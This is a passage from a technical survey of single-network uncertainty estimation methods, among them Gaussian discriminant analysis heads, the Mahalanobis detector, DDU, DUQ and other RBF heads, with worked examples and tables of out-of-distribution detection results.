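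If the class at −2 instead has a variance of 4, its squared distance from $z = 10$ shrinks to $144/4 = 36$. Ignoring a constant common to both classes, its log density there is $-18 - \tfrac12\log 4 \approx -18.7$, while that of the class at +2 is still −32. The classifier therefore assigns $z = 10$ to the farther class, with log-odds of about 13. The class at +2 wins only between 0.34 and 6.33, and the wider class wins on both sides of that interval. Separate covariances thus don't prevent overconfidence, because the log-odds grow quadratically instead of linearly as a point moves away from the classes, in favour of whichever class has the largest variance in that direction. The total log density at $z = 10$ is −20.3, which still marks the point as unfamiliar.

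The spread term also matters near the data. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) describes GDA with equal class frequencies as a nearest-centroid classifier under the Mahalanobis distance, but this is exact only if the covariances have equal determinants. In the example with unequal variances, the point $z = 0.5$ is closer to the wide class (squared Mahalanobis distance 1.56) than to the narrow one (2.25), yet Bayes' rule chooses the narrow class because its density is more concentrated.

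With many features, the same term can distort the uncertainty score. Suppose one class has twice the standard deviation of another in every direction. An average member of the wide class then has the same total density $q(z)$ as an input at 1.5 times the usual distance from the compact class's mean. With 640 features, such an input would be an extreme outlier for the compact class, but a single threshold on $q(z)$ would accept or reject both inputs. The smallest Mahalanobis distance doesn't have this problem. Separate thresholds for each class, which Habib Zadeh and colleagues mention for a related head, would also reduce it.

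### Shared, per-class and diagonal covariances

The number of parameters to estimate depends on the choice of covariance. The table gives the parameter counts for ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50.

| Covariance | Distinct numbers | Images per estimate | Class boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2.1 million | about 1.28 million | flat |
| Per class | 2.1 billion | about 1,280 | curved |
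| Per class, diagonal | 2.0 million | about 1,280 | curved |

A diagonal covariance keeps the variance of each feature and ignores all correlations. It takes little compute and is easy to invert unless some feature is constant within a class, but it can miss the most informative deviations. Take two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, centred on zero. The points $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ both have a diagonal squared distance of 8. With the full covariance, the squared distances are 4.2 and 80, because the features usually rise together and only the second point departs from that pattern.

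A class can have too few images to estimate its own full covariance matrix. As *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) points out, a covariance estimated from $n$ points in $D$ dimensions has a rank of at most $\min(n-1, D)$. With 1,280 images in a class and 2,048 features, at least 769 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero, although their true variance is probably not zero. The matrix is therefore singular, so it has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

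The usual solution is pooling, which subtracts each class's mean from its features and computes a single covariance from all the residuals. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) notes that this multiplies the number of samples used in the estimate by the number of classes, which gives ample samples for ImageNet. Pooling assumes that all classes have the same covariance. It also fails if the whole training set is small. In the few-shot study, which classified the intent behind users' requests from five examples per class, a covariance computed from 60 examples gave poor OOD detection.

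Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{D}\, I$$

The factor $\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma/D$ is the average variance over all directions, so shrinkage pulls each direction's variance towards the average. If the average is 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, a variance of 0 becomes 0.1 and a variance of 10 becomes 9.1. Ledoit and Wolf derived a closed-form formula for the $\alpha$ that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance, and *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) uses it for anomaly detection. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) combines the formula with a pooled covariance and scores each detected object by its distance to the nearest class mean. The formula minimises error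 in the covariance, but the head uses the inverse, so the resulting $\alpha$ may not be the best one for detection.

Jitter adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every variance, just enough for the computation to run. AWS Fortuna's *Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.ddu*, from an open-source uncertainty library, tries jitter values in turn and stops once the log densities at the class means are all valid numbers. This criterion is numerical, but the choice of jitter can have large statistical effects. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, a deviation of 0.01 in a direction of zero estimated variance adds 100 to the squared distance. The head then measures mainly how far $z$ lies outside the flat subspace through the class's training features. This may still be a useful score, but it has little to do with a fitted Gaussian. A pseudoinverse instead ignores those directions, so an input that differs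 from the class mean only in those directions scores as a perfect match.

Reducing the number of features raises the same question of how to interpret small variances. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features* projects the features onto the directions that account for 99.5% of their variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions. *ReMaD* keeps only 95% of the variance, on the grounds that whitening magnifies noise in low-variance directions. But an unfamiliar input may stand out in one of these directions, as $(2, -2)$ does above, so the cutoff has to be tested on the task.

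Even an invertible covariance estimate fits its training points better than new ones. A Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 640 features, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the features were exactly Gaussian, the average squared Mahalanobis distance to the correct class would be 640 for training images and about 734 for new images of the same class, and distances would typically vary by only about 40 around either average. Pooling the covariance over all 50,000 training images reduces the average for new images to about 648. Anyone who uses per-class covariances should therefore choose the threshold on held-out data.

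### The Mahalanobis detector of 2018

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Kimin Lee and colleagues fitted class means and a shared covariance to the features of DenseNets and ResNets trained with a softmax head. Their uncertainty score was the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Assigning each image to the nearest class by this distance was about as accurate as using the original softmax head.

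The derivation above shows that shared-covariance Gaussians lead to a softmax over linear logits. They took this as a reason to think that features trained under a softmax might be Gaussian, but the converse doesn't hold. Multiplying every class density by the same function of $z$ and rescaling the class frequencies to match leaves the posterior unchanged, although the features may no longer be remotely Gaussian. ReLU features, for example, are never negative, so they can't be exactly Gaussian. The good accuracy shows that the class means and covariance capture how the classes differ, which is a weaker property than a good density fit. *MahaVar* (2026) still makes the same assumption, and mentions a later variant that rescales all feature vectors to length 1 to make the assumption more plausible.

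Lee and colleagues added two refinements to the basic score. Input perturbation changes each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that brings the features closer to the nearest class:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, d_{\hat c}^2(h(x))\big)$$

Here $\hat c$ is the nearest class, and the detector scores $\hat x$ in place of $x$. This helps if familiar images move closer to their nearest class by more than unfamiliar ones do, as they did in the experiments. Layer combination averages the features at the end of each block over image positions and fits separate means and a covariance for each block. It then sums the blocks' scores with weights from a logistic regression.

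The table shows what each part contributed for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data. The middle column is the percentage of OOD images detected at a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. ODIN is an earlier method that perturbs the input and rescales the logits.

| Score | Detected (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 86.6 | 96.7 |
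| Mahalanobis, last features only | 54.5 | 93.9 |
| with input perturbation | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| with layer combination | 91.5 | 98.4 |
| with both | 96.4 | 99.1 |

The distance alone beat softmax confidence but fell well short of ODIN. Adding either refinement was enough to beat ODIN, but both have drawbacks. Perturbation needs a gradient and another pass through the network, and the published algorithm repeats this for every layer it uses, so the detector is no longer as fast as a single pass.

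The refinements also need tuning. Lee and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights using 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the OOD set they tested on. A user who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs will look like cannot do this. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the tuning with adversarial images, which are familiar images altered slightly to raise the network's loss, in place of OOD data. The share of SVHN images detected fell from 96.4% to 75.8% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet and from 91.9% to 41.9% for the CIFAR-100 one. These results still beat ODIN under the same restriction, but much of the original performance depended on knowing the OOD data in advance.

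The OOD sets were also fairly easy, and none of the pairs tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Features from early blocks often detected Tiny ImageNet and LSUN (scene images) better than the last features did. Lee and colleagues had shrunk both sets to 32 by 32 pixels, so the early layers may have responded partly to traces of the resizing.

The head can also add new classes without OOD data or retraining the network, by computing each new class's mean and updating the shared covariance. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on half the classes of CIFAR-100 and added the rest one at a time. On a measure that combines accuracy on old and new classes, the Mahalanobis head finished at 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for a softmax layer retrained on a small memory of old examples and 32.9% for Euclidean distance to the class means.

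### DDU: density and entropy from one network

Mukhoti and colleagues dropped both refinements. They hypothesized that the 2018 detector needed them because nothing prevented feature collapse in its extractor. DDU relies on its normalized residual network to prevent collapse and fits GDA to the last features, with a separate covariance for each class. The total density $q(z)$ measures epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the original softmax head measures aleatoric uncertainty for inputs whose density is high enough.

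In the example with equal variances, the midpoint $z = 0$ passes the density test and has maximal entropy, so DDU classifies it as ambiguous but familiar. The point $z = 10$ fails the density test, so DDU ignores its near-zero entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest setting the density threshold from the training data, but the difference between 640 and 734 above makes this risky.

They also compared per-class covariances with a shared one for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The shared covariance was better only when SVHN was the OOD set. The ImageNet result is a little puzzling because the per-class covariances of 2,048 features are singular and the published algorithm doesn't correct for this. The calculation must have used some form of jitter or shrinkage, and its size may have affected the score as much as the choice of covariance did.

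### The objective mismatch

GDA already provides class probabilities, so keeping a second classifier may look redundant. Mukhoti and colleagues justify it by comparing what each model maximises. For a mixture with one Gaussian per class, the joint log likelihood of features and labels splits into two parts:

$$\log q(y, z) = \log q(y \mid z) + \log q(z)$$

Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA) maximises the average over the training data of log p(z, y) = log p(y | z) + log p(z), where z is the feature vector and y is the label. A softmax layer maximises only the first term, which is what good class probabilities require, while a density model should maximise the second. At the maximum of the sum, the gradients of the two terms add up to zero, so unless both are zero, a small change that improves the class probabilities makes the density fit worse. Both terms can reach their maximum together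 if the classes form well-separated clusters, but ambiguous inputs and wrong labels prevent this.

The example with means +2 and −2 shows how this happens. If both variances stay at 1 but 4% of the labels are wrong, the inputs labelled as the first class include a few from around −2, so GDA estimates a mean of 1.84 and a variance of 1.61. Its log-odds at $z = 2$ are 4.6, a probability of 0.99, although only 96% of the labels there are for the first class. A linear softmax layer fitted to the same labels has a flatter slope, about 1.55 per unit of $z$ compared with 2.28 for GDA, and gives a probability of 0.957. GDA is overconfident because its slope depends only on means and variances, which are estimated without comparing the resulting probabilities with the labels.

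Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with three classes in a plane and 4% label noise. The model trained for class probabilities had a loss of 0.179 on the labels and 5.30 on the density, where lower is better. GDA's losses were 0.217 and 4.76, and a mixture trained only for density had a density loss of 4.71. GDA was close to the best density model but clearly worse at class probabilities.

On CIFAR-10, the normalized Wide-ResNet was about as accurate with GDA (95.88%) as with its softmax layer (95.97%), but calibration error was 4.1% for GDA and 2.2% for the softmax. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on held-out data, lowered the softmax error to 0.85% without affecting the density. The same correction might close part of the gap for GDA, but the comparison does not include it. The softmax layer is still the sensible choice for class probabilities because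 it already exists and keeping it adds almost no overhead.

### DDU's original results

Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU with DUQ, SNGP and an ensemble of five networks, all using a Wide-ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are percentages averaged over 25 runs, and the last three columns give the AUROC on each OOD set.

| Method | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
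| Softmax entropy | 96.0 | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| DUQ | 94.6 | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP | 96.0 | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU | 96.0 | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.6 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DDU beat the other single networks and roughly matched the ensemble, although its lead over SNGP on CIFAR-100 was only 0.2 points. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, it was 8 points ahead of the ensemble on SVHN and level with it on Tiny ImageNet. These results made DDU a standard baseline, but they came from carefully trained networks on small images. Postels and colleagues later measured much lower figures.

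For ImageNet, the OOD set was ImageNet-O, which contains images from outside the 1,000 classes. Its compilers chose images that a standard network classified with high confidence, which put softmax entropy at a disadvantage. With a ResNet-50, softmax entropy was close to chance at 51.4%, the better of two scores from an ensemble of three reached 62.4%, and DDU reached 71.3%. With a wider ResNet, DDU reached 73.1%. The 2022 preprint gives Mukhoti and colleagues' DDU results as 59.4% and 63.2% for the same two architectures with the same accuracies, so the exact values deserve some caution.

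Active learning provided the clearest case for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. In active learning, a model repeatedly chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. An ambiguous digit is a poor choice because training on its label improves the model little. Mukhoti and colleagues built a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous digits from their Dirty-MNIST dataset. They had made the ambiguous digits by blending the internal codes of two digits in a generative model. They started each run with 20 labelled digits, then repeatedly added the five most uncertain digits from the pool and retrained the network.

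With feature density as the criterion, accuracy reached 70% at 240 labels. With softmax entropy it never rose above about 50%, because entropy is high for ambiguous digits and the pool was full of them. The gap was smaller on a pool of only ordinary digits, where DDU needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy and softmax entropy needed 245. An ensemble of three, using disagreement between members as its criterion, needed 155. The 60 to 1 ratio of ambiguous to ordinary digits in the first pool is extreme, so the first result is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its likely size.

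These experiments are weak evidence about the Gaussian fit itself. A ResNet-18 normally has 512 features, and 300 labels over ten classes is about 30 per class, so every class covariance must have been singular throughout. The density score therefore mostly measured distance from the few digits already labelled, which was evidently enough to find new and informative ones.

The same limit affects a check in which Mukhoti and colleagues trained on growing shares of Dirty-MNIST and found that the density of test images rose, as it should if density tracks epistemic uncertainty. The average log density went from about $-2.7 \times 10^{14}$ with 1% of the data (roughly 120 images per class) to $-7.9 \times 10^{13}$ with 2% (roughly 240) and −1,279 with 10% (roughly 1,200). The jump between 2% and 10% comes where the number of images per class passes the number of features, so it probably reflects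 the covariances becoming invertible more than any gradual gain in knowledge.

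## Training a radial basis function head

Gaussian discriminant analysis measures distances between features that the network learned for a softmax head. An RBF head uses distances during training, so the loss pulls each input's features towards the centroid of its class.

### Early RBF outputs

LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998 for reading handwritten characters, ended in an RBF layer. Its extractor produced 84 features, and each class had a target vector of 84 entries, each +1 or −1, that formed a 7-by-12 picture of its character. The network predicted the class whose target was closest to the features.

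The designers at first kept these targets fixed. The simplest loss is the average squared distance to the correct target, and if the targets can move, a network can reduce this loss to zero by making all targets equal and giving every input the same features. A second loss also penalised closeness to the wrong classes, which prevented this collapse and allowed the targets to move.

Softmax layers soon replaced LeNet-5's radial basis function output layer. Habib Zadeh and colleagues report that the change made training faster and slightly improved accuracy, and that LeNet-5 had relied on several tricks tuned to one digit dataset. The DUQ paper attributes the switch to saturating gradients and unstable centroids.

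The gradient of a Gaussian kernel nearly vanishes far from the centroid. With a length scale of 1, an example at distance $r$ from the centroid has kernel value $K = e^{-r^2/2}$. At $r = 5$, $K$ changes by only about 0.00002 per unit of distance, so a loss such as $(1-K)^2$ barely moves the example toward the centroid, even though it needs the largest correction.

*DeepLABNet* (Hryniowski and Wong, 2019) describes the same weakness in networks that use RBFs as activation functions. Gaussian functions tend to fail on inputs far from every centroid because all their outputs approach zero. A ResNet-20 reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with splines that grow with distance and 90.8% with Gaussians. But an uncertainty score needs outputs that approach zero far from the data, so an RBF head has to solve the training problem another way.

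### DUQ step by step

DUQ keeps the Gaussian kernel and changes the loss and the centroid updates. For each class $c$, the head multiplies the features $z$ by a learned matrix $W_c$ and compares the resulting $n$ numbers with a centroid $e_c$:

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c z - e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The factor $1/n$ turns the squared distance into an average per coordinate. With a length scale $\sigma$ of 0.1, a typical deviation of 0.1 per coordinate gives a kernel value of 0.61, 0.2 gives 0.135, and 0.3 gives 0.011. The head predicts the class with the largest kernel value. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) defines the uncertainty score as $1 - \max_c K_c$.

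The matrix $W_c^\top W_c$ has the same role as the inverse covariance in the Mahalanobis distance, but DUQ learns it through the loss instead of estimating it from the spread of the class. The distance for each class can therefore exclude variation that is irrelevant to that class, without forcing the extractor to discard it for every class. The disadvantage is that $W_c$ can be large. The CIFAR-10 version has 512 features and $n = 512$, so each class needs 262,144 weights, compared with 512 in a linear head. With 1,000 classes, the matrices alone would hold 262 million weights.

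The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L = -\sum_c \big[\,y_c \log K_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-K_c)\,\big]$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the correct class, $-\log K_c$ is proportional to the squared distance, so the pull gets stronger as the example gets farther away, which removes the saturation. The terms for the other classes push the example away from their centroids, strongly when it is close and very little when it is far. They also rule out LeNet-5's collapse, because if every input coincided with every centroid, each $K_c$ would be 1 and these terms would be infinite.

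Gradient descent trains the extractor and the matrices $W_c$, but not the centroids. Each centroid is a moving average of the projected features of its class. For each batch, which contains a set $B_c$ of examples from class $c$, DUQ updates a running count $a_c$ and a running sum $m_c$:

$$a_c \leftarrow \gamma a_c + (1-\gamma)\,|B_c|, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_{i \in B_c} W_c z_i, \qquad e_c = \frac{m_c}{a_c}$$

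The momentum $\gamma$ usually lies between 0.99 and 0.999. At 0.99 the influence of a batch halves after about 69 further batches, and at 0.999 after about 690. A high momentum keeps the extractor's target nearly stationary, and in the DUQ experiments it made training robust to the initial centroids. The DUQ paper argues that, if the weights stayed fixed, these updates would converge to the centroids that minimise the loss. This is exact only for the loss terms from a class's own examples. Examples of other classes also affect the best position for its centroid, though only slightly when the classes are well separated.

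The push terms can always shrink a little more if the classes spread farther apart, so without regularization the centroids move outward with every batch and never converge. DUQ prevents this with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights of the extractor, which discourages large features. The last term in the loss is the gradient penalty described earlier.

Moving averages are less stable when some classes are rare. Under the update above with $\gamma = 0.99$, if a class appears once in every 100 batches, its latest example contributes 63% of its centroid. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 reduces this to about 10%. *CertainNet* (2021), which adapts DUQ to object detection, reports that unbalanced classes and a varying number of objects made the size of the updates inconsistent and hindered convergence. Its remedies include regularizing the centroids' positions and limiting the influence of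 outliers.

### Choosing the settings without OOD data

The length scale determines how quickly the kernel value falls with distance from a centroid. It doesn't affect which centroid is nearest in a trained network, so it can change the accuracy only through training. In the DUQ paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues tried values up to 1 without the gradient penalty and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy, which was 0.1 for both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), whose method centres a kernel on individual training points, also chooses the kernel width by accuracy and reports that this works well in practice.

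Accuracy isn't always useful for choosing the length scale. On the two-moons problem, every length scale tried gave the same accuracy, but a good uncertainty map required a length scale between 0.05 and 0.5.

The weight of the gradient penalty needs a criterion other than accuracy because the penalty can lower accuracy. For Fashion-MNIST, with MNIST digits as the OOD test set, the DUQ experiments used a third dataset, NotMNIST, which contains images of letters, to choose the weight. The paper describes this as reasonable because a weight of 0.05 had the best AUROC on both NotMNIST and MNIST. But the NotMNIST results could not distinguish 0.05 from 0.5, since both weights had an AUROC of 0.946 there, while on MNIST 0.05 reached 0.955 and 0.5 only 0.932.

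For CIFAR-10, Van Amersfoort and colleagues needed no outside data to choose the weight. They chose the one whose uncertainty score best separated correct from wrong predictions on validation images. This is the more practical method. Hofman and colleagues still use the resulting CIFAR-10 settings for DUQ in their 2026 benchmark.

At test time, batch normalization has to use the means and variances from training. A batch made up entirely of OOD images has unusual statistics, and normalizing with them would make the images artificially easy to detect.

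### Low values for every class

DUQ's kernel values don't have to sum to one, so all of them can be low at once. The earlier example has one feature and class means at +2 and −2. With those means as centroids, a length scale of 1 and no projection, the kernel values at $z = 2$ are 1 and 0.0003. At $z = 10$ the larger one is about $10^{-14}$, which indicates that the input belongs to neither class.

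Dividing the kernel values by their sum removes this information. The ratio of the two values is $e^{4z}$, so at $z = 10$ the nearer class gets a probability of almost 1. GDA with a shared covariance is overconfident in the same way. Using the kernel values as logits in a softmax makes the classifier underconfident instead. Because the values lie between 0 and 1, the confidence can't rise above 0.73 with two classes or 0.23 with ten, even at a centroid.

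A normalised output can keep the option of rejecting every class if the denominator contains a constant. Habib Zadeh and colleagues show that LeNet-5's second loss amounts to this. In the notation used here, with a small constant $\varepsilon$,

$$p(c) = \frac{K_c}{\varepsilon + \sum_j K_j}, \qquad p(\text{none}) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \sum_j K_j}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the point $z = 10$ has a probability of almost 1 of belonging to neither class. The constant is in effect a threshold, because rejection is the most likely outcome when every kernel value is below 0.01, which happens when the point is more than about three length scales from every centroid.

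### One score for two kinds of uncertainty

The point $z = 0$ lies halfway between the two classes, and $z = 4$ lies on the far side of one of them. Both are two length scales from the nearest centroid, so their largest kernel value is $e^{-2} = 0.135$. DUQ therefore gives the same score to an ambiguous point and an outlying one, a weakness that Mukhoti and colleagues point out. GDA's total density differs between the two points by only a factor of two, so DDU depends on its second score, the softmax entropy, to tell them apart.

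The full set of kernel values does distinguish $z = 0$ from $z = 4$. The second-largest value is also 0.135 at $z = 0$, but only $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ at $z = 4$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the probabilities at $z = 0$ are 0.48 for each class and 0.04 for neither, while at $z = 4$ they are 0.93 for the nearer class and 0.07 for neither. DUQ's score is the same at both points because it uses only the largest value.

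Training can reduce the problem. If half the labels at some point belong to one class and half to another, the loss is lowest when both kernel values are 0.5, which the network can achieve by placing the two centroids close together. DUQ learned higher uncertainty where two Gaussian clouds of points overlapped. But an input that is 1.18 length scales from one centroid and far from all others also has a largest kernel value of 0.5, so the score cannot distinguish the two cases. The DUQ paper leaves a formal way of separating them to future work. In the active-learning experiment described earlier, where most of the available digits were ambiguous, Mukhoti and colleagues found that DUQ did significantly worse than feature density.

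### DUQ's original results

The table gives the AUROCs from the 2020 experiments, which used a three-layer convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The likelihood ratio comes from generative models, which take more compute to train.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| DUQ without gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
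| DUQ | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Softmax, ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.930 |

On Fashion-MNIST, nearly all of the improvement over softmax came from the RBF head. On CIFAR-10, the head alone was worse than softmax, and DUQ outperformed softmax only with the gradient penalty. The paper suggests that CIFAR-10 classes vary more internally, which encourages the network to collapse diverse images onto their centroid. Centre loss raises the same concern.

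Without the penalty, DUQ was about as accurate as softmax. Both reached 92.4% on Fashion-MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 DUQ reached 94.2% and softmax 94.1%. This was important at the time because RBF outputs were considered hard to train.

A second test combined familiar and OOD images, rejected the most uncertain ones and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every accepted OOD image as an error. DUQ beat the ensemble on Fashion-MNIST, even though the ensemble was 1.2 points more accurate on the clothing images alone. The two performed about equally on CIFAR-10.

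### More classes

Mukhoti and colleagues left DUQ out of their CIFAR-100 comparison because its one-versus-rest loss did not converge. They don't explain why. The imbalance in the loss may contribute, since each example has one term that pulls its features towards the correct class centroid and 99 that push them away from the others. A network that can't yet distinguish the classes minimises this loss by giving every class a kernel value of 0.01, where the pull and the pushes cancel on average. Training has to move the network out of that state, which is probably harder with 100 classes than with ten.

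Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, list a CIFAR-100 result for DUQ of 79.7% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.777 against SVHN. This is weak evidence that DUQ trains reliably on CIFAR-100, because they took some of their figures from earlier literature without marking which ones. They also describe the extractor as a residual feed-forward network of 12 layers with 128 units each, which is hard to reconcile with accuracies of 80% on CIFAR-100 and 96% on CIFAR-10.

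### A loss with a margin and a reject option

The deep-RBF networks of Habib Zadeh and colleagues drop the exponential and train on the distances directly. The distance to class $k$ is $d_k = \lVert A_k^\top z + b_k\rVert_p^p$, with a learned matrix $A_k$ and offset $b_k$, and $p$ equal to 1 or 2. For an example of class $y$, the loss is

$$d_y + \sum_{j \neq y} \max(0,\; \lambda - d_j)$$

The first term pulls the example towards its own class. The other terms push it away from each wrong class, but only until the distance reaches the margin $\lambda$, so the loss does not spread the classes apart indefinitely. Gradient descent can train the offsets too, without a moving average. At test time the classifier rejects an input if its smallest distance exceeds a threshold. If the user has examples that belong to no class, the loss can push them away from every class in the same way, which makes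 the accepted regions more compact.

On MNIST, the best version with this loss reached 99.22% accuracy, compared with 99.06% for the same extractor with a softmax head and 98.93% for the same distance with LeNet-5's loss. The best version projected its ten features onto only two dimensions per class, so at least eight directions have no effect on the distance to a given class. Using a pseudoinverse in GDA has the same weakness.

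Habib Zadeh and colleagues tested rejection with adversarial attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label. They tried all nine wrong labels on each of 100 digits and set the threshold so that the classifier kept 98% accuracy on clean digits. A single-step attack succeeded for 0.79 labels per digit, compared with 1.8 for the softmax network. An iterative attack succeeded for 3.93 labels, compared with 1.03 for softmax, although it had to distort the images about 3.5 times as much. Training with added noise reduced the iterative attack's success count to 0.76. The softmax network had no reject option, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the RBF head. The test also provides little evidence about ordinary OOD inputs.

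### Prototypes shared by all classes

DDAR, the method of Zhang and colleagues, inserts a layer of 64 or 256 trainable prototypes between the extractor and a DUQ-style head. The prototypes don't belong to particular classes. For each prototype, the layer outputs the exponential of the negative cosine similarity between $z$ and that prototype. The head then measures the distance from the vector of these outputs to the class centroids. DDAR replaces the gradient penalty with two extra losses, one meant to keep the prototypes distinct and one that discourages reliance on a single prototype. Minimising the first loss as printed would make the prototypes more similar, so its sign needs checking before implementation.

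Zhang and colleagues present DDAR as a solution to feature collapse, but their proof doesn't rule out collapse because it gives only an upper bound on how much the layer stretches distances. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of $z$, so the features $z$ and $10z$ receive the same score. This discards a useful signal if unfamiliar images tend to have short feature vectors, as Pearce and colleagues found.

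The reported results are nevertheless good. With SVHN as the OOD data and CIFAR-10 as the training data, DDAR with 256 prototypes had an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.939 for DUQ and 0.947 for an ensemble of ten. For CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 0.829, 0.777 and 0.832. The doubts about the extractor also apply to these numbers. In a separate test, which used the language model BERT to recognise requests outside 150 known intents, DDAR reached 0.969, level with SNGP and ahead of DUQ's 0.917. It reached 0.961 with 64 prototypes.

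### Heads from 2025 and 2026

Some recent heads use centroids or prototypes mainly to make predictions easier to explain. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives each class a prototype that lists which human-readable concepts are present, so a user can trace uncertainty to individual concepts. *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trains without labels, using learned centres and widths.

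Ray and Srivastava's *VOLTA* (2026) combines learned prototypes with ordinary cross-entropy and temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10, they report a calibration error of 0.010, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for ten other methods, and an OOD AUROC of 0.802. Accuracy was only 86.4%, well below the 93.2% DUQ reached in 2020, so the results may not carry over to stronger extractors. Training with cross-entropy over the classes also means that the outputs can't be low for every class at once.

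In *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025) keep that option and stack four or five RBF layers on a frozen extractor. With stacked layers, training tends to represent one class by the zero vector, which is also the output for inputs far from every centroid. The network then assigns anything unfamiliar to that class with high confidence. To prevent this, they scale down each layer's output if the input was far from all centroids in an earlier layer. At first, training made some kernels so wide that no input counted as far away and the scaling had no effect, so they also reduced the output of wide kernels.

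The head uses a one-versus-rest loss like DUQ's, yet it trained successfully on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The loss alone doesn't explain DUQ's failure, then, and a frozen extractor may make the task easier. The table shows AUROCs in percent for near-OOD and far-OOD data, using features from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels. The relative Mahalanobis distance is a GDA score that subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together.

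| Score | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 86.7 / 90.3 | 83.9 / 87.3 | 67.8 / 73.0 |
| Multi-layer RBF head | 96.0 / 97.6 | 89.2 / 93.2 | 78.8 / 92.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 98.3 / 99.2 | 95.2 / 97.5 | 83.8 / 96.3 |

The RBF head was far better than softmax confidence, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.4 points. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which requires only means and covariances, beat the RBF head in every column. Across all the tests with DINOv2 and CLIP, another large pretrained model, the relative Mahalanobis distance did better in 14 of 16 comparisons. An RBF head can't improve the features from a frozen extractor, and on this evidence it uses them less well than a fitted Gaussian does.

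## Putting a Gaussian process on the features

An RBF head describes each class by a single centroid. A Gaussian process head compares an input with a set of reference points, which can be the training examples themselves, and it returns a variance along with each class score. The comparison uses a deep kernel, which is an ordinary kernel applied to the features:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x, x') = k\big(h(x), h(x')\big) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

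The difference matters when a class isn't compact. Suppose the features of one class form two tight clusters at −3 and +3, and the length scale is 1. The centroid is at 0, in the gap between the clusters, so an RBF head gives a kernel value of 1 to an input at 0 but only 0.011 to the training data. A GP with a noise-free reference point in each cluster has a variance of 0 at those points and 0.9998 at the middle of the gap. Training an RBF head would probably pull the two clusters together, but a GP doesn't require this.

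### From deep belief nets to deep kernel learning

In *Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes* (2007), Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained a deep belief net (a layered generative model) on unlabelled data, put a Gaussian kernel on its top layer of features, and then fine-tuned the network by backpropagation. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) describes this as apparently the first model of its kind to use the marginal likelihood as its training objective. In *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression* (2014), Calandra, Peters and colleagues dropped the unsupervised stage and learned the features and the Gaussian process together from labelled data. They wanted to model sudden jumps that standard kernels smooth over, such as the change in the forces on a robot when it touches something.

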